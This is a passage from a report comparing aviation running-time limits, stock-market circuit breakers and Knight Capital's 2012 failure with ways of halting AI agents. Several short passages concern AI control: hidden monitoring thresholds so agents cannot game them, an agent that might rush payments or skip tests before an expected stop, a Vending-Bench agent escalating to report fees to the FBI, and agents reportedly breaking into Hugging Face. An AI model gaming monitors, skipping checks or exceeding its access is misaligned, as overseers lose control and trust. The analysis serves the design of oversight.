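In 2015 the FAA issued a numerical running-time limit for the Boeing 787. Boeing had found in laboratory tests that a counter in the aircraft's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, putting each unit into a protective "failsafe" mode (Federal Register, 2015). If an airline had switched on all four main units at the same time, they would all enter this mode together and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight. The FAA warned that the pilots could lose control.

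The order does not give the size of the counter, but the arithmetic suggests one. A signed 32-bit counter can reach 2,147,483,647. If it adds one every hundredth of a second, it runs out after:

2,147,483,647 ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 = 248.55 days

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the match with the FAA's 248 days is very close.

The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the aircraft's electrical power completely at least every 120 days. An airline that missed one power-down would reach the next at 240 days, still eight days short of the overflow. Each power-down took about an hour of work, which the FAA estimated would cost $85 per aircraft. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required airlines to install new software, which ended the need for power-downs.

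The failsafe mode was also a safety measure, and a reasonable response to a fault in one generator. It became dangerous because the four units ran the same software and could have started at the same time. A company that started a hundred AI agents at midnight, all with an eight-hour limit, would have a similar problem when they all stopped at 8 a.m.

In both of these cases, engineers knew the cause and could calculate the limit from it. Other reasons for limiting running time are less specific. In *Stupid Software Errors*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, David Haworth (2015) wrote that many control systems have a specified maximum running time. They often check for hidden hardware faults when they start up or shut down, so a system that never restarts never runs those checks. This reason would apply even to a machine that did not get worse with running time.

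### Planned restarts

Programs that run for weeks often decline more gradually, a process called software ageing. A program may request memory and fail to return it, leave files open, or let rounding errors build up as the Patriot's did. In *Software Rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues at AT&T proposed restarting the program from a clean internal state before it fails.

Suppose a program has 4,000 megabytes of spare memory and leaks 20 megabytes an hour. It will run out of memory and crash after 200 hours, perhaps in the middle of a busy afternoon. Restarting it every Sunday night, after 168 hours, frees the leaked memory and prevents the crash, even though the leak is never fixed.

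Huang and colleagues modelled such a program as starting in a robust state, then moving into a state in which failure is probable, and from there either crashing or restarting as planned. Planned restarts also take the program out of service, so they can increase total downtime. They may still save money, because an hour of downtime scheduled for a quiet night usually costs much less than an unexpected hour during the day.

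The model depends on the program passing from the robust state to the fragile one. If the program is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its thousandth, restarting it interrupts the work for little or no benefit. Planned restarts would therefore help AI agents only if an agent becomes more likely to fail in any given hour the longer it runs. This is different from failing more often on long jobs, which would happen even if the risk per hour stayed constant.

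### Do agents decline over a long job?

Task length, running time and context length are easy to confuse. Task length is how long the work would take a person, and running time is how long the agent has been working by the clock. Context length is how much text the model is currently taking in, including its instructions, earlier steps and tool results.

The three can grow at different rates. An agent that waits all night for one calculation runs for hours but adds almost no text to its context, while one that reads a few large files can fill much of its context in minutes.

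AI agents do worse on longer tasks, but this alone does not show that they get worse as they run. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord found that a very simple model explained METR's measurements well. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, where a task's length in minutes is the time a human would need to do it. If such an agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, it will succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour ones.

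An agent with a constant failure rate does not get worse as it runs, but a longer task gives it more chances to fail. Restarting it halfway would not help. If it has a 50% chance of completing each hour of a two-hour task, its chance of completing the whole task is 25% with or without a restart.

OpenAI's success rates on research tasks fit ageing even less well. With a constant chance of failure per hour, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so the 46% on tasks worth two to four human hours would fall to about 21% on tasks worth four to eight. The actual figure was 35%. But staff choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may give it long ones only when those look suitable. Some tasks probably also fail at the start, for example because of unclear instructions, and these failures would not double with the length of the task.

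There is better evidence that models get worse as their context gets longer. In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models on simple tasks while varying the amount of text. The models became less reliable as the text grew, even when the task stayed the same. In one experiment, models answered questions about past conversations better when they received only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than when they received the full history of about 113,000 tokens. The researchers worked at Chroma, which sells software for finding relevant text, so they had an interest in this result, but the comparison is straightforward.

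The content of the earlier text matters as well as its length. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues gave models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% worse on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models tended to guess the missing details early and keep building on those guesses after later messages had contradicted them. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message.

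That is fairly close to software ageing, because something builds up during the session that makes the model worse, and a new session with the same information removes it. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to gather their instructions into one message and start a new conversation.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step was easy, but a run used more than 20 million tokens, far more than a model could take in at once, so the agents had to rely on notes.

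The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In some of these, the model forgot its orders or misunderstood when deliveries would arrive, and then rarely recovered. In one run, the agent wrongly believed its goods had arrived, couldn't find them, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when the agents failed and when their memory filled up, as there should have been if full memory had caused the failures. The agents seem instead to have failed because they made a particular mistake, early or late in the run, and could not drop it afterwards.

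All three experiments used models from 2025, which newer ones have overtaken. In a later version of the vending test, which lasts a simulated year, the leading models of early 2026 turned $500 into several thousand dollars. The mistakes may therefore have become rarer, but it is harder to tell from the final balances whether newer agents recover better from them.

Most proposed limits would measure clock time, but there is less evidence that agents get worse with clock time than with any other measure of run length. None of these experiments shows agents getting worse merely because hours have passed, which is another reason to count tokens or actions instead of hours.

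### What a fresh start discards

AI agents do not tire. A pilot's brain works less well after 14 hours of duty, but the model behind an agent normally stays the same throughout a run. The only things that change are the text in its context, its notes and files, and the results of its earlier actions. If an agent does worse in its tenth hour than in its first, one of those changes must be the cause, or the work must have become harder.

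A fresh start therefore helps only if it discards the thing that caused the decline:

| Cause of the trouble | Effect of a fresh start |
|---|---|
| Too much old text in the context | Removes it, unless the new session loads the same text again |
| A wrong guess early in the session | Removes it, unless a summary carries the guess forward |
| A false statement in saved notes, or an email already sent | None, as with a watchdog restart |
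| A task that is too hard for the model | None |

Restarting worked for both the Patriot and the 787 because the error existed only in the clock, which the restart set to zero. The restart erased nothing else that either machine needed, except any target the Patriot was tracking at the time.

An agent usually does need to remember some things from its last session. It may have learned that one test fails for harmless reasons, or that the user wants a certain file left alone. The agent itself usually decides what the new session should know, by writing a summary before it stops. If it has misunderstood the task, the summary may well contain the same misunderstanding, which will look like established fact to the agent that reads it. A night's sleep restores pilots without making them forget the day before, so the rules for pilots never had to cover this problem.

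Part 117 requires ten hours of rest because people need about eight hours of sleep. An AI agent can start a new session within seconds, and one left idle for ten hours would resume with the same context and the same errors. Copying the pilots' rest period would only give a person more time to check the agent's work.

Developers could test whether restarts help their own agents by giving an agent the same set of long jobs twice, once in a single run and once with a fresh start every two hours from a summary the agent writes itself. They could then repeat the restarts with a summary written by a person who had read the log. If only the person's summary improved the results, the benefit of the limit would come from having a person read the log, and automatic restarts would add little.

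## How do trading halts work, and do they calm markets?

When prices move far enough, a trading halt stops everyone in the market at once, including traders who have done nothing unusual, whereas a duty limit stops one person after a set number of hours.

American exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the Black Monday crash of October 1987. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, had fallen by more than 20% in a day. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, says regulators reasoned that a pause would let people calm down and gather information, so that they could stop trading in a panic.

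Another reason for halts, according to *Critical Market Crashes*, is that they give brokers time to reach their clients for new instructions or for more "margin", the deposit that investors must top up when a trade goes against them. But a halt also traps people who need to sell, and some may sell early to avoid this. The same work notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict halts in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. Three countries are weak evidence, since their markets may have had other reasons to fall further.

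The American market-wide halt tripped only once between 1988 and the start of 2020, in October 1997. It did not trip during the flash crash of May 6, 2010.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. Investors were worried about Greek debt that day, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%.

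At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself if the shares it owned fell. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

The fund left the selling to a program that aimed for 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. When the fund had sold on this scale before, using manual trading and several programs that did consider price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time they took about 20 minutes.

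| Time | What happened in the E-Mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of the contracts, sell about 2,000 of them, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders trade 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, and the exchange pauses trading |
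| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and then recover |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. By passing the same contracts back and forth, they raised the volume without giving the fund more real buyers, and the program responded by selling faster. At its rate of 9 per cent of volume, the 27,000 contracts traded in those 14 seconds would have justified selling about 2,400 more over the next minute, although high-frequency traders had added only 200 to their holdings.

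Meanwhile, buy orders in the E-Mini market fell from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 and about $58 million by 2:45.

A watchdog timer would not have stopped the selling program, which was running smoothly and hitting its target. The program was flawed because it used trading volume as a proxy for buyers' demand.

### What five seconds changed

The pause came from stop logic, a device at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-Minis trade. Some traders leave "stop-loss" orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the next order. Stop logic pauses trading when these orders would push the price outside a set range, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM). Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades go through.

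In those five seconds, the pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it still sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, while prices were rising. So the pause worked by giving other traders time to place orders while the price was not moving, and enough of them did, rather than by restraining the fund. Five seconds gives a person little time to react, so programs probably placed many of these orders.

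CME Group, which owns the exchange, credits the pause with leading to the rally. As evidence, it notes that the E-Mini had been falling almost exactly in step with the equivalent shares. At the pause the E-Mini stopped falling, while the share market, which had no such mechanism, kept going down. The company is praising its own product, but the timing is striking.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, are less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of some share trades were reaching the market late, and that the delay began growing at about the time the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling these reports as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have stayed away because they didn't trust the prices they saw, and returned once they could tell which were old. The researchers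 call this idea preliminary, and allow that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

### Stocks that nobody paused

The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved too far, so that staff could work out what was happening. After the E-Mini fell, many of these systems paused at about the same time.

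Each firm had good reasons for stopping, since the prices might be data errors, or the exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave it with holdings it didn't want. But these were the firms that normally stood ready to buy. Some withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand and could follow only a few stocks because volume had risen nearly tenfold. They faced the problem Bainbridge described, in which people have to take over from a machine when the work is hardest.

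Sell orders were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that firms posted only to meet a duty to quote prices. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50. That evening, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

If every AI agent has its own automatic stop, many agents could respond to the same warning sign and all stop together, as the Boeing 787's generators could have done. Other people may be relying on the service those agents provide.

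The pause in Chicago did not apply elsewhere. According to CME Group, shares of Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture were still falling while E-Mini futures were already rising.

### Who caused it?

CME Group disputes the role that the official account gives the fund. By its figures, the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. CME had an interest in defending the fund, which was trading on its exchange, but its figures broadly fit the regulators' own.

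The American government later also blamed Navinder Sarao, who traded from London and used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them, a practice called spoofing. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his false orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the market on 6 May, until he cancelled them at 2:40. He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders.

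Sarao's admission is good evidence of what he did but weaker evidence of what it caused, because he was in no position to know its effects. Aldrich and colleagues studied every order in the E-Mini market to the millisecond. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices, and concluded that a large sale in a nervous market, as described in the official account, was enough to explain the crash.

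Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *‘Flash Crash’*, argue that the market was fragile because the traders who usually stand between buyers and sellers will take on only so much risk, and the selling exceeded that limit. In their data, high-frequency traders kept trading in the same pattern as prices fell, and that pattern included selling just before a fall.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen point to the links between markets. Traders who buy in one market and sell in another when prices differ normally keep those prices together. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that this trading broke down just before the crash, and that the shares where it broke down first were also the first to crash. He adds that the true cause is still unknown.

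These explanations are mostly compatible, since a large sale does more damage in a market with few buyers and broken links. The pause didn't depend on any of them, because stop logic responded to prices and orders. It acted years before researchers had finished arguing about the cause, which is a large advantage over a device that has to diagnose a problem before acting.

### The rules that followed

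In the U.S. Senate's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), SEC chairman Mary Schapiro told senators two weeks after the crash that no market-wide halt had tripped, because the Dow had lost about 9% at its lowest point and the first threshold at the time was 10%. She proposed a five-minute pause in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% or more within five minutes.

Exchanges later replaced that pause with price bands, and the current market-wide thresholds came into force in April 2013.

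| Rule | Trip condition | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, first level | S&P 500 is 7% below the previous day's close | All American share trading | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, second level | 13% below | All American share trading | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, third level | 20% below | All American share trading | Rest of the day |
| Single-stock price band | Quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | That share, on every exchange | Five minutes, or longer if needed |

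The first two market-wide levels apply only until 3:25 p.m., because a pause shortly before the close would leave little time to trade afterwards.

For most large companies, a price band blocks trades more than 5% above or below the share's average price over the last five minutes. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can sell it for less than $38, so Accenture could not fall to a cent in three minutes under these rules. The 2010 proposal would have paused trading only after the price had moved.

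A market-wide halt is triggered by how far prices have fallen since the previous day's close, while a price band limits how fast a single share's price can move. A share that loses 1% every five minutes would be down about 11% after an hour without ever touching a 5% band. Designers of limits for AI agents face the same choice. A cap on spending per minute would stop a sudden burst but allow slow, steady overspending, which only a cap on the total would catch.

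### Three tests

On 24 August 2015, after a weekend of worry about China, the Dow fell more than 1,000 points within minutes of opening. The S&P 500 did not fall the 7% needed for a market-wide halt, so only the price bands on individual securities triggered pauses. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, an average of nearly three each.

Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which trade like a share but own many other shares. Traders usually keep a fund's price close to the value of what it owns by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning some of the underlying shares had not opened or were paused, so traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth. Fewer were willing to buy, so prices hit the bands and triggered pauses, which left traders with even less information. The rules treated every security separately, although the prices depended on one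 another.

China's experiment in January 2016 went worse. Its new rules paused trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell by 7%. The index triggered the pause on two of the first four trading days, and both times its loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. The authorities then abandoned the system.

China's first threshold was tighter than the American one, although Chinese share prices normally moved more. Chen argues that a more volatile market should have a wider threshold, because a tight one interrupts ordinary trading. China's two thresholds were also close together. Once trading resumed after a 5% fall, a drop of only two more points would halt trading until the next day, which gave nervous investors a reason to sell immediately.

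In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the American market-wide circuit breaker halted stock trading four times in ten days. Each halt lasted 15 minutes and came after the S&P 500 had fallen 7%.

| Date | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous day |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | Down 12.0% |
| 18 March | Down 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market ended lower than it had been when the halt began. That doesn't show that the halts failed, since the pandemic was going to damage many companies whether or not trading stopped. Shares also never reached the second threshold, and the one-cent trades of 2010 did not recur.

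In 2021 a working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts for the regulator. It concluded that they had worked as intended and calmed the market without causing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds and the 15-minute pause. Chen, however, found no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as prices approached the threshold, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

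### Trading through the night

Regulators designed the market-wide halts and price bands for the ordinary session from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., so longer trading hours will test these rules again. In November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, which planned to trade shares for 23 hours each weekday, and larger exchanges have since made similar plans.

Fewer people trade at night, so a moderate order can move the price a long way. A threshold that suits the afternoon might trip constantly at 3 a.m., when the fewest staff are available to assess the situation. E-Mini futures, which already trade almost around the clock, have an overnight price limit instead of a halt. The price may not move more than 7% either way, but trading continues within that limit.

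*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) tested price limits and trading halts in a simulated market, whose "agents" are simple trading rules, not the AI agents this report covers. When mistaken orders caused the fall, limits and halts worked about equally well if they had the same range and timing. A price limit was less effective if it measured price changes over too short a period, and many sell orders piled up just above the limit.

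### The magnet effect

A halt might also cause the fall it is meant to stop, through a "magnet effect" in which prices move faster towards the threshold because traders expect the halt.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how the prospect of a halt could push prices down even if nobody panics. Shareholders normally adjust their holdings as news arrives. During a halt they can't, so they bear a risk that they would usually sell. As a halt becomes more likely, holding shares becomes less attractive, and more people want to sell before trading stops. The price has to fall far enough for somebody else to buy and take on the risk. That fall brings the price closer to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely still.

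Suppose trading halts when the index falls 7%. When the index is down 2%, a halt is unlikely, so the rule hardly affects anyone's decisions. When it is down 6.5%, one bad headline could trigger a halt and prevent every shareholder from selling for 15 minutes, so someone who would otherwise have waited has a reason to sell now.

The model lets the researchers compare the same market with and without a halt, which is impossible in real life. They also checked its predictions against every E-Mini trade from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to the nearest threshold, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became likelier than sharp rises, and trading increased. Volatility also rose faster close to the threshold, as the model predicts.

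This is good evidence that markets behave differently near a threshold, but showing that the threshold causes the difference is harder. American markets come close to a 7% fall only on terrible days, when people would be selling quickly anyway. The predicted acceleration helps distinguish the two explanations, though fear alone can also cause acceleration.

In the model, whether halts leave investors better or worse off depends on why people trade. If most are trying to share risks sensibly, a halt interferes with that, but if many are speculating irrationally, it can protect them from their own mistakes.

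### Evidence against it

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, found the opposite in the same crisis. Its *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* describes a study of the four halts in March 2020. After trading resumed, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading immediately before the halts, which the federation considers inconsistent with a magnet effect. The federation's members run the halts, so it has an interest in their success, but others can check its findings about how people traded.

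Evidence from China is mixed. Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, found that neither volatility nor the chance of a price fall rose in Chinese index futures as a halt approached. But sudden price jumps, which earlier studies had not looked for, did become more likely. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, note that nearly three decades of research have not settled whether halts are useful.

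Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Chen and colleagues followed index futures over seven years, while the federation looked at shares around four halts. Futures are a quick and cheap way to reduce risk across a whole portfolio, so a worried investor might sell futures and leave the shares alone. That would produce heavy trading in futures and restraint in shares. This is only a guess, but following the same investors in both markets could test it.

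A halt could also make prices worse beforehand and better afterwards. Most of the federation's favourable results concern what happened after trading resumed, while the model predicts harm as prices near the threshold. The overall effect would then depend on how often the market comes close to the threshold without reaching it, because on those days investors face the worse prices without getting a pause. Such days would be more common with a tight threshold, which fits China's experience, than with one that prices rarely approach.

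Whether a halt helps probably also depends on why prices fell. In the simulated market, halts helped against mistaken orders, and a pause gives people time to notice a mistake. It can't do much about bad news that is true. By this reasoning, the five-second pause in 2010 was more likely to help than the halts of March 2020, because prices in 2010 had fallen much further than any news justified.

Changing what triggers a halt might reduce the problem. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds a magnet effect in a different model, and shows that a halt triggered by volatility instead of price would have a weaker one. Chen similarly advises regulators to look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working properly, such as disorderly trading, before closing it.

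A limit on AI agents could also have a magnet effect. An agent that expects to be stopped in ten minutes might rush to send a payment or skip its last tests, especially if its developers reward it for finishing. Unlike a trader, though, an agent doesn't have to know when the limit is coming.

### Halts for economies of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) borrows most directly from these markets. It considers a future in which many AI agents hire one another and trade services. It argues that such a group could reach general intelligence even if no single agent has it, because each can supply a skill that the others lack, and that testing the agents one at a time would miss this.

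They propose keeping these agents in a controlled market, with four layers of protection. The first layer, the design of the market itself, includes circuit breakers, which would slow or halt agents automatically to prevent a rapid chain of failures. Signs that could trip one include:

- a sudden rise in how often agents deal with one another
- one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources
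- agents creating new tools at an unusual rate

The response would be graduated. Mild measures would raise the cost of transactions or limit how many requests certain very active agents could make, and the most extreme would pause all "non-essential" activity. Stock markets similarly escalate from a price band on one share to a halt for the whole market. The milder measures would avoid some of the harm that comes from stopping everyone at once.

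The first sign needs care because counts of activity can mislead. Regulators concluded from the 2010 crash that high trading volume is not a reliable sign of a healthy market. It isn't a reliable sign of trouble either. Thousands of agents filing tax returns on the last permitted day would deal with one another unusually often for a harmless reason, and two agents could plan something harmful in a few messages.

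Someone also has to decide beforehand which activity is essential and therefore exempt. In 2010 the firms whose absence did the most damage were ordinary traders who were free to leave, and few people would have considered them essential before they left.

The restart rule differs most from stock market practice. An exchange reopens after a period known in advance, while Tomašev and colleagues would keep agents paused until someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. This is safer if the danger is real, since 15 minutes may not be enough to find out what a large group of agents has been doing. But regulators took nearly five months to publish their full account of the 2010 crash, and researchers were still disputing it years later. Classifying a problem takes less work than fully explaining it, but without a deadline or a clear standard of proof, a pause could last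 a long time, and the people losing money would press for a quick verdict.

Tomašev and colleagues would also hide the details of the monitoring from the agents, to stop them gaming it. This might prevent a magnet effect, because an agent can't rush to act before a halt if it doesn't know the threshold. Exchanges, by contrast, publish their thresholds, so investors can plan for a halt and check that the exchange follows its own rules. Agents could also learn roughly where a hidden threshold is after tripping the breaker several times.

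The proposal includes no experiment, so there is no evidence yet about how often such breakers would trip or whether they would act in time. The 2010 crash was at least an accident, and the programs involved were not trying to avoid the pause.

### One price, many agents

A halt in the E-Mini market is simple to enforce because every order goes through one exchange, which can stop matching orders. Halting trading in American shares was already harder in 2010, because the same shares traded on a dozen exchanges and various private venues. Regulators had to get uniform rules in place across all these venues before a pause could stop trading in a share everywhere.

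AI agents are far more scattered. One agent might use a model from one company, run on a second company's computers and act through the websites of 20 others. Each company sees only part of what the agent does. If the model's provider cuts the agent off, its owner may be able to switch to another provider or run a freely downloadable model on their own machine.

An exchange also has authority over its participants, who trade under its rules, and it can identify the firms behind their orders. Tomašev and colleagues try to recreate this by requiring every agent in their market to have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. They also want any stop to extend to work an agent has delegated, since halting that agent achieves little if others carry on with its instructions.

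This could work for agents that stay inside the market, and a completely sealed market would be easy to halt. But the researchers acknowledge that the market is economically valuable only if its agents can affect the outside world, and that every connection to that world could let harm escape.

Price is also an unusually convenient measure. Every trade moves or confirms it, everyone can see it, and a 7% fall means roughly the same thing whoever caused it. No similar measure summarizes the conduct of AI agents. Spending, messages, errors and computing use can all look normal while an agent sends private records to the wrong person, and they can all surge when agents are doing exactly what their users want.

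The closest equivalent to an exchange is a single company running many agents on its own systems, as OpenAI was when a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face. Such a company can see what its agents are doing and has the authority to stop them all, so it could impose a halt without anyone else's agreement. It would still have to decide what to measure, and a poor choice can do harm. In 2010 the fund's program sold faster and faster because its selling rate was tied to trading volume.

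## Why did Knight Capital need 45 minutes to stop its own software?

A kill switch cuts off only one participant, unlike an exchange-wide halt, and a firm can use one on itself at any moment. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes even though the firm had full authority over it. Knight lost more than $460 million.

The fullest account is the SEC's 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, so the order gives only the SEC's version, but it is detailed and Knight agreed to its publication.

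Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares at the time. The fault was in SMARS, its automated order router. A router takes a customer's order, called the parent order, and sends smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it has bought or sold everything the customer wanted.

### One server out of eight

The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order that determined which code the router ran.

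Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. If a customer wanted 500 shares and the router bought 100 at a time, it should have stopped after five purchases, but without the count it would keep buying.

Knight began installing the new code on the router's eight servers on 27 July. A technician missed one, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. The reused flag still started Power Peg on the missed server.

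The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began sending automated e-mails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of them before the open. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders long after it had filled the parent orders. From 212 customer orders, it produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but that part was not connected to the router.

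The trades also moved prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. A market-wide halt would have been of little use because Knight was buying some shares and selling others in nearly equal amounts, so their effects on an index would largely have cancelled out.

### Looking for the fault while it ran

As the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up in the "33 Account", but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. Knight used it to temporarily hold several kinds of trades, including those its systems could not match to a customer's order.

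Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, made the software harder to stop. It showed positions but not the limits on them, so the person watching had to already know each limit. It sent no automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports that morning were inaccurate.

The technology team then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The order gives no reason for this, but going back to the previous version is a normal response to trouble on the day of a software change. The previous version contained Power Peg, so the repair spread the fault to those seven servers.

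If the team had disconnected the router first, a wrong guess about the cause would have done little harm. Knight had no procedures telling staff how to respond to a serious incident. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

People without that guidance could understandably hesitate. Disconnecting the router would certainly have interrupted service to customers, while the next repair might have solved the problem within a minute. That reasoning can seem sensible at every point in a 45-minute failure, which is probably one reason the decision should be made in advance, by someone who isn't in the middle of the emergency.

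### The limit that could have acted in a second

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the total positions in the 33 Account, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion "short", meaning that it had sold shares it did not own. The limit would have come into play almost at once:

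```
Total positions:        $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion
Time:                   45 × 60 = 2,700 seconds
Average growth:         $6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 = about $2.5 million a second
Time to reach $2 million:   2 ÷ 2.5 = about 0.8 seconds
```

This rate is an average, and the positions may have grown more slowly at first, when only one server was at fault. Even at an eighth of the average rate, they would have passed $2 million in under seven seconds.

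The final loss was about 7% of the positions. If the positions had grown steadily and always lost the same share of their value, the cost of a slower stop would have been roughly as follows:

| Time until the router stops | Positions by then | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $150 million | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $100 million |
| 30 minutes | $4.4 billion | $310 million |
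| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

A very alert person who stopped the router after one minute would have prevented most of Knight's loss, but the firm would still have lost about 60 times as much as it would have with an automatic limit that worked within a second. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for pausing a suspicious agent may be quick enough for one that writes code, but it would have been far too slow for Knight's router.

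Automatic limits can also stop a system that is working properly. The 33 Account held several kinds of positions, so a busy but ordinary morning might have pushed it over $2 million and cut off Knight's customers unnecessarily. The firm could have reduced that risk by setting a higher limit for blocking orders. At its average rate, the faulty software would have reached even a $50 million limit in about 20 seconds.

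Knight knew how to build such a limit. One of its trading groups had certain strategies that shut down automatically when their losses went too far. The firm had several other controls too, and each had a gap where this fault occurred:

| Control | Does it act without a person? | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on incoming customer orders | Yes | They came before the router, and the fault was inside it |
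| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market's | Yes | It did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as these had |
| $2 million limit on the 33 Account | No | Nobody had connected it to the router |
| PMON monitoring tool | No | It could only show trades that had already happened |
| Shutdown when losses passed a limit | Yes | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

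An earlier accident had given Knight a chance to look for these gaps. In October 2011 a trading desk went on using test data after a weekend exercise, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system so that it would stop offering prices after a trade, but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons.

### The rule Knight broke

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident. It adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and the last of its requirements took effect a year later, eight months before Knight's accident. The rule covers brokers that have direct access to exchanges. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block two kinds of order before it reaches the market:

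- orders that would take a customer or the firm past a pre-set limit on credit or capital
- orders that look like mistakes, because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones

Brokers must also review their controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply.

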